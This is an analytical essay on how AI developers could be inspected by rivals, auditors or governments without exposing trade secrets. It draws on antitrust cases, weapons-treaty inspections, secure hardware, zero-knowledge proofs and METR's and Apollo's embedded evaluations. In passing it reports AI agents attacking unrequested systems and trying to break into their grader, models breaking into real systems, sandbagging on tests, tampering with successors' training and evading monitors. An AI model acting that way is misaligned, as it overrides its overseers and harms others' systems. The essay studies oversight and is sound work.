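Banking, electricity and other industries have information sharing and analysis centres for cybersecurity. A bank that receives a new kind of malicious email can report it to its centre, which can warn the other banks without naming the one that was attacked. These warnings are mostly about attackers rather than members, so the centres are a poor model for peer inspection.

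Patient safety organisations are closer to what peer review would need. A 2005 federal law lets hospitals send them reports and analyses of medical errors and near misses. Patients' lawyers generally cannot obtain this material or use it in court, though they can still get ordinary medical records.

A similar law for AI could ease the fear that a competitor's written warning would become evidence in a lawsuit, a fear that may have contributed to the failure of the planned testing deal between OpenAI and Anthropic. But people harmed by a model might lose their best evidence that the developer knew of the danger. Congress could limit that loss by protecting the reviewers' opinions while leaving the developer's own logs and test results available to courts.

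### The old rule on surveys

For nearly 30 years, American companies had a simple test for whether an intermediary's figures were safe to share. In 1993 the Justice Department and the FTC told health-care providers that they would normally leave certain surveys of prices and wages alone. American Action Forum, a think tank, lists the conditions:

- A third party had to manage the survey.
- The data had to be more than three months old.
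- Each published figure had to include at least five contributors, none of which could account for more than 25 percent of it.
- The figures had to be combined enough that nobody could identify a contributor's data.

According to Health Law Advisor, the agencies described the rule as a "careful balancing". A hospital has good reasons to use a survey to find out whether its wages are competitive, but competitors could use the same survey to agree on what to pay. Companies in other industries also came to treat the rule's conditions as a guide.

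The Justice Department withdrew the rule in February 2023, calling it and the related guidance "overly permissive on certain subjects, such as information sharing". The FTC followed in July. According to the National Law Review, senior Justice Department official Doha Mekki had singled out the conditions for information exchanges in a speech the day before the announcement, and the Department said it would not replace them. Companies now have to judge each exchange on its facts.

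### Why averages give secrets away

An average hides much less about each company when only a few contribute to it. Suppose three AI developers each report how many safety incidents they had to an intermediary, which announces an average of 12. A developer that had 6 incidents can work out that the total was 36 and that the other two had 30 between them, or 15 each on average.

If an average covers only two developers, each can calculate the other's figure. For example, if the average is 12 and one developer had 6, the other had 18. In general, if *n* companies have an average of *A*, a company whose own figure is *x* can calculate the average for the others as (*nA* − *x*) / (*n* − 1).

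Companies can learn more by combining what they know. If the three developers average 12 incidents and two of them share their counts of 6 and 10, those two can work out that the third had 20. A new member's count can also be inferred. If a fourth developer joins and the average rises to 14 while the other counts stay the same, the total has gone from 36 to 56, so the newcomer had 20.

The intermediary could publish a range instead. If it says only that the average was between 10 and 15, the developer with 6 incidents can work out that the other two averaged between 12 and 19.5. A range protects those two developers better but makes it harder to tell whether the industry is getting safer.

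The old survey rule would cause a different problem. If five developers averaged 12 incidents each, the total would be 60, and any developer with more than 15 would account for over 25 percent of it. The intermediary would therefore have to withhold the figure when one company was having far more incidents than the rest, which is when the others most need to know.

### Meat processors who saw through the masks

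Agri Stats collected data on costs, output and prices from most of the large American chicken, pork and turkey processors and sent them detailed reports without company names on the figures. The Justice Department sued it in 2023. The complaint, printed in the Federal Register's *United States et al. v. Agri Stats, Inc* (2026), alleges that many processors worked out whose figures they were reading.

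Agri Stats made this easier by listing the plants that had contributed to each report. It also gave some figures to four decimal places, so a processor that recognised a plant in one table could find it in others by matching the number. Tyson held regular meetings, which it called the "naming process", to identify its pork competitors. An employee of Butterball, a turkey company, boasted of being able to pick out companies in one report "with 100% certainty".

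Some product categories had only two sellers. The reports gave each processor the average price and the total amount sold, so a processor in one of those categories could calculate exactly what its only competitor was charging.

The people at the intermediary were also a weak point. According to the complaint, an Agri Stats account manager told Cargill how its turkey prices compared with those of other suppliers at particular supermarkets. A former Agri Stats employee who had moved to the chicken company Pilgrim's told a colleague which report could help identify competitors.

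The government's economist found that pork prices fell by up to 14.7 percent and turkey prices by up to 13.6 percent after processors stopped using Agri Stats. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) explains a proposed settlement under which Agri Stats would stop its price reports, stop identifying contributors and sell most of its remaining reports to anyone who wants them.

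The Department also said in its statement that an exchange between competitors is riskier when the information is sensitive, specific, recent and reliable. Agri Stats audited what processors sent in, which reassured each of them that the others weren't lying. An AI safety body would have good reasons to want recent, specific and verified information, and using stale or vague data to reduce its legal risk would make its work less useful. It would do better to exclude prices and release plans, and to give its detailed findings only to the company it had inspected.

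Agri Stats also gave reports only to processors that supplied complete data. Kolt and colleagues proposed a similar rule for AI developers. According to the complaint, Agri Stats's rule kept meat buyers from seeing what their suppliers knew. AI developers could avoid this problem by publishing their combined safety findings.

### When the intermediary sets the price

RealPage's rent software went further than Agri Stats because landlords could benefit from competitors' data without seeing it. Its recommendations drew on competing landlords' private records of applications, leases, renewals and empty apartments.

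Landlords could reject the software's recommendations. But the government alleged that they and RealPage knew it would bring landlords' prices into line, and that it had special rules that tended to push rents up. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) quotes them as saying that "a rising tide" lifts all ships. Gail Slater, the Department's antitrust chief, said RealPage was "replacing competition with coordination" (Fortune, 2025).

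A judge has since approved the federal settlement, which did not require RealPage to admit wrongdoing, WSOC-TV reported. A group of states argues that the deal does not end their own claims, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. Strupp (2026) reported in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* that renters will receive nearly $360 million from separate settlements that a court approved in October.

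The three sets of rules differ a good deal:

| | Old survey rule | Agri Stats settlement | RealPage settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributors to each figure | At least five | At least three for most major figures, five for new price categories | Competitors' private data mostly banned when recommending a rent |
| Largest contributor | 25 percent | 70 percent, or 50 percent for new price categories | No limit of this kind |
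| Age of data | More than three months | 45 days on average, and 90 days after a production decision | At least 12 months, for training the software |
| Outside monitor | None | Seven years | Three years |

The settlement seems to set looser limits on Agri Stats's largest contributor than the old rule did. But it also bans Agri Stats's own price reports, and a monitor would watch how the company handles everything else.

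An AI safety intermediary would have to be careful with advice as well as data. If it told each developer how its safety testing compared with the industry average, a company that tested for two weeks might do more after learning that the average was six, but one that tested for ten might do less. The government's economist found that meat processors were nearly twice as likely to raise a price that looked low as to cut one that looked high, because they made either change only when it suited their profits. Commercial pressure in AI favours less testing, so comparison with an average could easily lead careful companies to test less. A minimum standard would avoid this better than a ranking.

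### What a clean team for AI might look like

In *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors*, Abbott (2026) recommends that new antitrust guidance encourage safeguards such as clean rooms, independent administrators and access controls when technology companies share information. A peer review of an AI developer could adapt those safeguards from merger practice.

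Suppose a team has to check whether OpenAI properly tested a new model's hacking ability before release. It might have five members: one engineer each from Google and Anthropic, two testing specialists from independent groups, and a lawyer employed by the scheme. Engineers from two companies could check each other's fairness, though OpenAI would then have two competitors on the team. Neither engineer could currently work on product planning, pricing or training the next model. OpenAI could object to a reviewer with a conflict of interest, but it could not pick the team, because audit firms that chose their own reviewers seem to have got lenient ones.

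The team would work in a room at OpenAI, on computers with no internet connection, and leave their phones outside. The computers would record every file the team opened, and the team's notes would stay in the room. The team would choose which tests to examine from a complete list, and OpenAI's staff would rerun some of them while the team watched. Because OpenAI would supply the computers, the independent specialists would also have to compare some of the files with the originals.

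The independent specialists could examine the prompts and tools that get the best work out of the model, and ask one of the two engineers to look at an item only when they could not judge it themselves. For some claims, cryptographic methods might remove the need for anyone to read the records.

Only a short report would leave the room. It would state whether OpenAI had kept each promise, broken it or not provided enough evidence. OpenAI would get the details and could ask the lawyer to remove a secret from the short version, but could not change the verdict. If the model had failed the hacking test only because it had ten minutes for each task, the report might say that the test was too weak to support OpenAI's conclusion, but it would not give the model's score with more time. Even so, a competitor could guess that the model does better on long tasks.

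After the visit, the engineers would stay away from related work for a period that depends on what they saw, since test scores go out of date much faster than methods do. Twelve months would be a reasonable compromise for a visit that did not cover training methods.

Developers could also lend engineers to the scheme for 18 to 24 months, as nuclear operators do with INPO. By the time the engineers returned to their employers, much of what they had learned on their early visits would be out of date. They could spend their last few months training new reviewers instead of visiting companies, which would shorten the cooling-off period they needed afterwards.

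OpenAI would struggle to prove how much a leak had cost it, so the contract could set a sum in advance for the engineer's employer to pay. The sum would have to be a reasonable estimate of the harm, because American courts may refuse to enforce one that is really a punishment. The scheme could also bar the employer from sending reviewers for several years. An outside investigator checking for a breach would need to see which projects the engineer had worked on since the visit, so Google and Anthropic would have to open some of their own records too.

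### Who is left to do the reviewing?

The hardest problem for an AI clean team is that the people best qualified to join it are also those whose later work would benefit most from what they saw. Mergers mostly avoid this problem because an accountant can value a competitor's contracts without experience setting prices, so the buyer loses little by keeping its sales managers off the team. But to judge whether a test brought out everything a model can do, a reviewer has to know how to bring it out, and developers use the same skill to build better products.

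A developer could send people who work only on safety, but Kolt and colleagues point out that some safety methods also make models more useful. Retired engineers would have no employer to help, but the field moves so fast that their knowledge would soon be out of date. Independent specialists are the obvious alternative, but there may not be enough of them.

Keeping engineers away from their usual work would also be expensive. If five developers were each reviewed twice a year, with two engineers from competitors on every team and nobody serving twice, the reviews would take 20 engineers a year. With a twelve-month bar, about 20 would be off their usual work at any time. Companies might respond by sending people they could easily spare.

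A scheme could use fewer engineers by sending the same ones to every developer. They would become better reviewers, because they could compare how different developers handle the same problem. But they would also know more about the industry's unreleased work than anyone else in it, and any developer would want to hire them. California generally does not enforce contracts that stop people from working for a competitor. A bar on related work could bind the company that lent an engineer, but it probably would not bind an engineer who resigned and joined another developer. The developers that engineer had inspected would then have to rely on the engineer's promise of confidentiality.

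## Can a safety claim be checked without revealing the secrets behind it?

A safety claim can be checked without revealing the secrets behind it if the claim is narrow enough. An inspector can find out whether a tank contains nerve agent without learning how the factory makes its pesticides. Similarly, a computer can certify a model's test score without showing anyone the model. A treaty provides for chemical inspections of this kind, but most of the AI versions are still prototypes.

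### What a chemical plant may cover up

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, international inspectors visit commercial plants because many ingredients of chemical weapons have ordinary uses. A country that suspects another of cheating can also request a "challenge inspection" of any site in that country. The inspectors cannot come from either country, though the accuser may send an observer.

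The host negotiates what the inspectors see, under rules called managed access. The treaty's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* lets the host remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. The host can also limit sample analysis to checking for chemicals on the treaty's lists, and have the inspectors choose some buildings at random instead of entering all of them.

In return, the host must make every reasonable effort to show that what it covered is unrelated to the suspected violation. It might lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. California's rules on AI safety frameworks impose no such duty, so a developer that blacks out a paragraph does not have to prove in some other way that the hidden text is harmless.

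*The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) describes trial inspections that British officials held at their own government's sites. The officials concluded that they could offer some form of access to any building, however sensitive. They also found that inspectors grew suspicious when a host was too helpful. No country requested a real challenge inspection in the treaty's first five years, so this evidence comes from trials.

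### Why the chemical industry agreed

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the trade body behind Responsible Care, began supporting a ban on chemical weapons in 1978. Its members no longer made them, and opposing a ban would have hurt their image. They also wanted to help write the rules rather than have others impose them, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study for the US Congress.

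After a 1989 conference in Canberra, chemical companies from several countries regularly advised the negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention and helped shape its protections for business secrets. In 1991 they asked for inspections to cover many more plants, chosen at random, so that the burden would not fall mainly on Western companies. The president of a chemical industry association later told the Senate that the association had put the inspection rules through repeated "live-fire tests" (FAS's *Industry, business support CWC*).

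In one American trial, the organisers took a Monsanto engineer to an unfamiliar Monsanto plant in Louisiana, with instructions to spy. In two and a half days, the engineer learned enough from looking around and reading records to save a competitor significant time and money.

The Office of Technology Assessment thought this might be a worst case, because the engineer had no inspection duties and was supervised less than the rest of the team. It expected the treaty to increase industrial espionage only slightly, since a company that wanted a rival's secrets could more easily bribe an employee than plant a spy among the inspectors. This argument is less reassuring for AI developers, because a peer inspector would already work for a competitor.

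### The biological protocol that collapsed

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but has no system of inspections. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol to add one, but the talks collapsed after the United States rejected the draft on 25 July 2001.

Commercial secrecy was one of the reasons the US government gave for rejecting the protocol. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, said that visits could expose companies' confidential information while having "almost no chance of discovering anything useful" at guilty sites abroad, according to Whitehair and Brugger in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*. Mahley also said that the protocol would do little to deter cheating and would not sufficiently protect American biodefence research. The US government also complained that some countries were using the talks to undermine export controls.

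BWPP's *Civil society preparations for the 7th BWC Review Conference 2011* records that the American drug industry's main trade group had raised the same worry about confidential information in 1998. But FAS's *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective* reports that drug and biotechnology trade groups had supported the chemical treaty, so they did not object to inspectors on principle.

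Some people think the talks would have failed whatever the United States did. Ward (2004), in *The BWC Protocol*, argues that Russia wanted definitions that would have sheltered illegal work, and that Iran and other countries would have blocked any deal that did not loosen export controls. But an official in Geneva told Whitehair and Brugger that the United States was the only country at the last session that did not support the protocol. A former adviser to President Clinton said the Clinton administration would have embraced it.

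Industry secrecy therefore contributed to the collapse but probably did not cause it. The US government had its own secrets to protect and doubted that the inspections would work. Protecting companies' secrets may have added to those doubts, because the more a site can hide from inspectors, the easier it is to argue that they will find nothing.

The biological inspectors would also have had a harder question to answer than chemical inspectors do. As Ward explains, the treaty's ban depends on what an activity is for, and a laboratory can grow the same germ for a vaccine or a weapon. A chemical inspector can often test a sample for a listed substance and get a yes or no. Asking whether an AI model scored above 50 percent on a particular set of hacking tasks resembles the chemical question, while asking whether its developer is careful enough is more like the biological one.

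### Testing a secret model with secret questions

A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a computer chip. It encrypts its memory so that even the machine's owner should be unable to read it, and it can sign a statement of exactly which program it is running. Nvidia offers this feature on its AI chips as "Confidential Computing". *Attestable Audits* (Beresford, 2025) proposes using such hardware for safety tests when the model's owner and the auditor do not trust each other.

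Suppose developer A has an unreleased model and developer B has 500 private questions that measure hacking ability. A will not hand over its weights. B will not hand over its questions, because A could train the model on them. A sealed test could work like this:

1. A and B agree on a test program and both read every line of it. The program sets how long the model gets for each question, which tools it can use, how to mark the answers and what may leave the machine.
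2. Each company calculates a fingerprint of its own file, a short code that would change if anyone altered the file, and gives the code to the other.
3. They rent a machine from a company that neither controls. The chip signs a statement that it is running the agreed program, and both companies check the signature against the chip maker's records.
4. A sends its weights and B sends its questions, both encrypted. Each releases its decryption key only to the sealed part of the chip.
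5. The program checks the fingerprints, puts the questions to the model and marks the answers.
6. The machine releases a signed certificate with the fingerprints and the score, say 31 percent, and erases everything else.

Both companies have to trust the chip maker. According to *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), this means trusting its secret keys, its built-in software and the chip's resistance to side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from clues such as how long a calculation takes. Anyone who extracted a chip's signing key could forge a certificate. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) warns that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against a well-funded state.

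A takes the bigger risk, because B can write new questions after a leak but A cannot get stolen weights back. Both companies also need chips that support this kind of protection, and Song notes that Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips do not. Google runs its models on TPUs and Anthropic uses both kinds, so either might have to adapt its model to other hardware before the test. If Google added this protection to its TPUs, competitors would have to trust a chip designed by the company they were testing.

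### Where a cheat could get in

The certificate shows which file was tested, but not which file A's customers or staff use. A could train a version to fail at hacking, submit it for the test and then release a more capable one. Song lists other substitutions a provider might make to save money, such as a smaller model, a less precise copy of the weights or a shorter reasoning time.

To rule this out, A would also have to run the released model, and any copies its staff use internally, on sealed chips so that B could compare the fingerprints. Every update would change the fingerprint, so the companies would need a rule for when an update requires a new test.

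A could also submit the right model and still get a misleadingly low score, even if the chip worked correctly. This would happen if A withheld the prompts and tools that bring out the model's best work, or if the model recognised the test and did badly on purpose.

B can also cheat. A cannot see the questions, so B could make them unfairly hard or easy. B could also run many small tests to learn in detail where A's model is strong. The companies could limit the number of tests and have a neutral expert read the questions beforehand.

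A sealed test would also make honest mistakes harder to find. OpenAI caught its grader's errors in the 2025 Claude tests by reading the answers, but nobody reads the answers in a sealed test. The companies could let a clean team read a sample, but the team would then see some of what the chip was supposed to hide.

### Proofs that don't need a trusted chip

A zero-knowledge proof uses mathematics in place of the sealed chip. A publishes a fingerprint of its weights. Each time the model answers a question, A's computers produce a proof that a model with that fingerprint gave that answer. B can check the proof without learning anything else about the weights.

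Until recently, these proofs were far too slow. *DiFR* (2025) cited a system that took 803 seconds to prove each step of a model with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up its weights). At that speed, proving an answer of 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) would take about 18 days.

A year later, *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reported proving that 4,096 tokens came from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on a single graphics card, for about 6 cents. Proving still took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. Each proof also reveals a little about the weights, and Solberg calculates that a secret model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs.

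FlashProve, an Anthropic system that Solberg describes, hides the model's weights. It has produced proofs for Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's 400-billion-parameter model, though by default each proof covers only one token of an answer. According to Song, proving takes 71 to 93 times as long as a normal system needs to read the same text.

Both systems prove the computations of a whole-number version of the model rather than the original, because AI models normally use arithmetic whose rounding can vary slightly between runs. In one test, Sable's whole-number version agreed with the original about the most likely next token only 86 percent of the time. For the models tested, its scores on two standard benchmarks were within two percentage points of the original's, but a gap that size could matter for a model close to a danger threshold.

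Song proposes checking the original model instead, by proving randomly chosen pieces of its computation. The prototype took 450 seconds to prove a response from a model with only 0.6 billion parameters. Under the prototype's default settings, a company could skip almost half of the computation and still pass.

Faster methods exist, but they give up some secrecy or certainty. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a check that takes milliseconds on a 7-billion-parameter model, where an earlier zero-knowledge system took more than six minutes. The check assumes that different models leave recognisably different traces when they run, and each proof reveals some of the weights.

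A zero-knowledge proof would solve only half of the problem for A and B. A's computers need the questions to prove the answers, so B would have to reveal its questions. B could write new questions for every test, but experts take a long time to write good ones.

### Counting the computing

A test certificate doesn't cover other models that A may have trained. Records of computing use can help reveal them, because training a frontier model takes thousands of chips running for months.

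Scher and Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 chips for 90 days, which comes to 21.6 million chip-hours. It declares jobs that used 20.6 million chip-hours, and an inspector confirms them. If training a model above an agreed size takes at least 5 million chip-hours, the undeclared 1 million are too few to train such a model.

The inspector could confirm the declared jobs by rerunning a sample of them in a data centre that both sides trust. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests two further checks. Devices on the cables between chips could record the data that passes through, and power meters could show whether the chips were busier than A said.

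This method shows how much training took place on the chips the inspector knows about, but not whether the resulting model is dangerous. A could rent more chips in secret, and better training methods reduce the number of chip-hours a powerful model needs. A neutral body would have to read the records and report only whether the total added up, to keep A's next training run secret from competitors.

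Researchers are also working on proofs of the training itself. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), the main proving step took 16 to 131 seconds for a 512-token sample, on models of up to 13 billion parameters. Frontier models, however, train on trillions of tokens.

### What is ready to use

Developers could start using managed access and staff interviews now. Secure hardware is the most promising technical tool for a test between two rivals, because only it can hide both the weights and the test questions. The ratings below are judgements based on the research above.

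| Tool | What it can show | Main cost or weakness | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed access | Whether a specific suspicion is justified | A skilled visitor still learns something | Usable now, with rules adapted to AI |
| Secure hardware | That a particular model got a particular score | Both sides must trust the chip maker | Chips are on sale, but may not withstand a state |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | That a particular model gave a particular answer | Roughly 40 to 90 times the normal computing time | Research systems, tested on open models of up to 400 billion parameters |
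| Compute records | How much training took place on known chips | Hidden chips, and the need for a trusted data centre | Mostly designs |
| Interviews and whistleblowing | What staff know about broken promises | People can lie or stay silent | Usable now |

Baker and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that many of the technologies they described had not yet been built or tested against serious attempts to defeat them. Zero-knowledge proofs have advanced quickly since then, so the table may soon be out of date. But B still could not tell from a faster proof whether A had submitted its most capable model or used its best tools.

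### What a certificate cannot judge

INPO's reviewers also judge management, staffing and working habits, which none of the technical tools can measure. A certificate showing that a model scored 31 percent on a hacking test would not reveal that the testing team was understaffed, that a manager discouraged the team from looking further, or that engineers routinely ignore warnings from the monitoring system.

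To learn that, an inspector has to talk to employees and watch them work. Baker and colleagues include interviews and whistleblower programmes among their six main ways to verify an AI agreement, and consider them relatively simple to set up. How well these methods work depends on how many people know about a violation, how loyal those people are to the company and how well they can lie. Interviews can expose secrets, since an engineer explaining why a test went wrong may have to explain how the model works.

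## Could independent auditors or governments inspect in place of rivals?

Independent auditors could do most of what a peer inspector would do, and some have started. In autumn 2026, METR finished eleven weeks of work at Anthropic, where it saw evidence Anthropic withholds from competitors. Government testers have examined frontier models too. But auditors cannot make a developer act on what they find, and the US government's reviews of new models are voluntary.

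### The plan for AI audits

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to check whether a developer's safety and security claims are true, and to judge its practices against its own policies, the law and the best work in the industry. Their audits would cover four kinds of risk:

- People could misuse a model, for example to attack computer networks.
- The model could behave in ways nobody intended.
- Thieves could steal the weights or customers' data.
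- Widespread use could cause social harm, such as addiction to AI.

Auditors would examine the whole company, because a model that does well in tests can still cause damage if staff supervise it badly. They would interview employees and read records of training, computing use and management decisions.

The plan has four levels of assurance. At level 1, the best current practice in January 2026, auditors mostly examine a particular system and take much of what the company says on trust. At level 2, they see more confidential material and look at how the company as a whole manages risk. At level 3, they take even less on trust, and at level 4, they could rule out serious deception. Brundage and colleagues recommended level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies, but did not think levels 3 and 4 were feasible yet.

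Suppose a developer claims that it monitors every AI agent its staff use. A level 1 audit might confirm that the monitoring system exists and catches obvious misbehaviour. At level 2, auditors could ask engineers whether they ever switch it off and compare the answers with a sample of logs. Only a level 4 audit could rule out that the company had deliberately left some agents out of the logs.

To protect secrets, a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive records at the company's premises, under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could summarise material too sensitive for any outsider to read. The company's board, executives and sometimes a regulator would get the full report, and the public would get a summary or redacted version. This arrangement resembles a clean team in which nobody works for a competitor.

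Each audit finding would also list the conditions it depends on and lapse when they change, because a model update can make a finding misleading within days.

The plan would require auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and the AI industry. Standard contracts would stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor. A body like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of listed American companies, would check the auditors' work. These rules address most of what went wrong when the big accounting firms reviewed one another, though no developer has to accept them. The plan's many contributors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, which would probably gain from a larger market for audits.

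### What METR thought of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic regularly publishes reports arguing that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and METR has reviewed several of them. In May 2026, METR found that one report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI that automates AI research, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version (METR, 2026).

Anthropic's next report, *Risk Report* (2026), included a long section on misalignment, which means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The argument rests on eight claims. Three of them are that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, that severe unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from misalignment Anthropic knows about.

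METR published its response on 20 October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight because they relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. METR made minor changes after hearing from Anthropic but kept its conclusions.

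The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low, but they thought this was mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold them, since describing how models get past a monitor could help someone else do the same. But people who read only the public report would have trusted the monitoring more than METR did.

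A review like this can expose a weak argument, but reviewers need to see the underlying records to uncover a problem that the company left out of its report.

### Amodei's three steps

Amodei promised that kind of access in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the program that was grading their work. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

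The essay proposes three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access like that of its own employees. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess how it trains its models.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. This is the step for which Amodei sought an antitrust waiver.
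3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, whatever its competitors did. Amodei calls it the key to verifying any promise to slow down. Ough (2026) reports in *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* that evaluators would get desks, badges and access to training and safety procedures. They could publish their main findings on risks, incidents and practices, and describe any access they did not get, and Anthropic would have no editorial control.

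Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why the evaluators need to work inside the company. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Those tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model could also do harm inside the company long before release, perhaps by tampering with its successor's training. And much of the risk depends on whether the company's monitors cover every use of the model and how staff respond to a warning.

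### Has Anthropic kept the promise?

Anthropic has carried out at least part of it. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work with employee-like access. The biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture are also working as evaluators. Anthropic and other companies had already signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

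Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices, using its equipment and internal tools. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that the company can still require them to remove certain sensitive findings.

Preparing files for METR, an outside evaluator, led Anthropic to an incident it had missed. In July 2026 the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems. While gathering transcripts for METR in August, staff noticed a set that the search had overlooked, and it contained a fourth case. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, according to its *An alignment assessment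 of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

### Eleven weeks inside

In the fullest outside assessment so far, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on model performance, computing power, staffing and the use of AI, but it did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

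The whole assessment took about 27 person-weeks. An INPO review of one nuclear plant, in which about 20 people work for five or six weeks, could take 100 to 120 person-weeks. So the deepest audit of a frontier developer, which covered a single question, used roughly a quarter as much labour.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. The speedup estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the method, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models.

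The assessment also showed why it helps to have an outsider read the private version of a report. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that a factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

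In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### What the public could not see

METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the redactions were meant to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to say that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

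Anthropic's explanation is the best evidence yet that a developer will show an auditor more than it would show a competitor. The company let METR read this material but withheld it from the public specifically to keep it from other developers, so an engineer from OpenAI could not have done the same assessment on the same terms.

Because of the redactions, nobody else can check METR's reasoning. Much of the redacted evidence was open to more than one interpretation, so other experts might have reached a different conclusion. They can at least see from METR's list what kind of evidence they are missing.

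On 27 November, a committee of Britain's House of Commons wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not provide the unredacted report or the missing information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

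Regulators could read such material in confidence, as Brundage and colleagues propose. That would not satisfy the public, but METR would no longer be the only outsider able to judge the evidence.

### Have other developers followed?

Altman and Musk backed Amodei's plan within hours, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Depending on the assessment, these evaluators can see source code, training data, monitoring systems and model versions saved partway through training.

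Apollo is sending six people for four months. They will test four claims:

- Training did not encourage the models to work against OpenAI.
- Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- The models have not tried it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. METR also has a preliminary agreement to test OpenAI's monitoring.

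OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but cannot ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. The rule for conversations with employees is stricter. If an engineer tells Apollo that a team switched off a monitor for a weekend, for example, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

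This rule makes some sense, because an employee can be mistaken. But it gives OpenAI considerable control over evidence about working habits, which often comes only from talking to people. INPO learned much of what it knew about Davis-Besse by watching and questioning staff.

Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and the choice of the four groups, but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access. That seems right, since OpenAI is granting access for particular assessments rather than opening the company to a permanent team. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's part looks more like contract work, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

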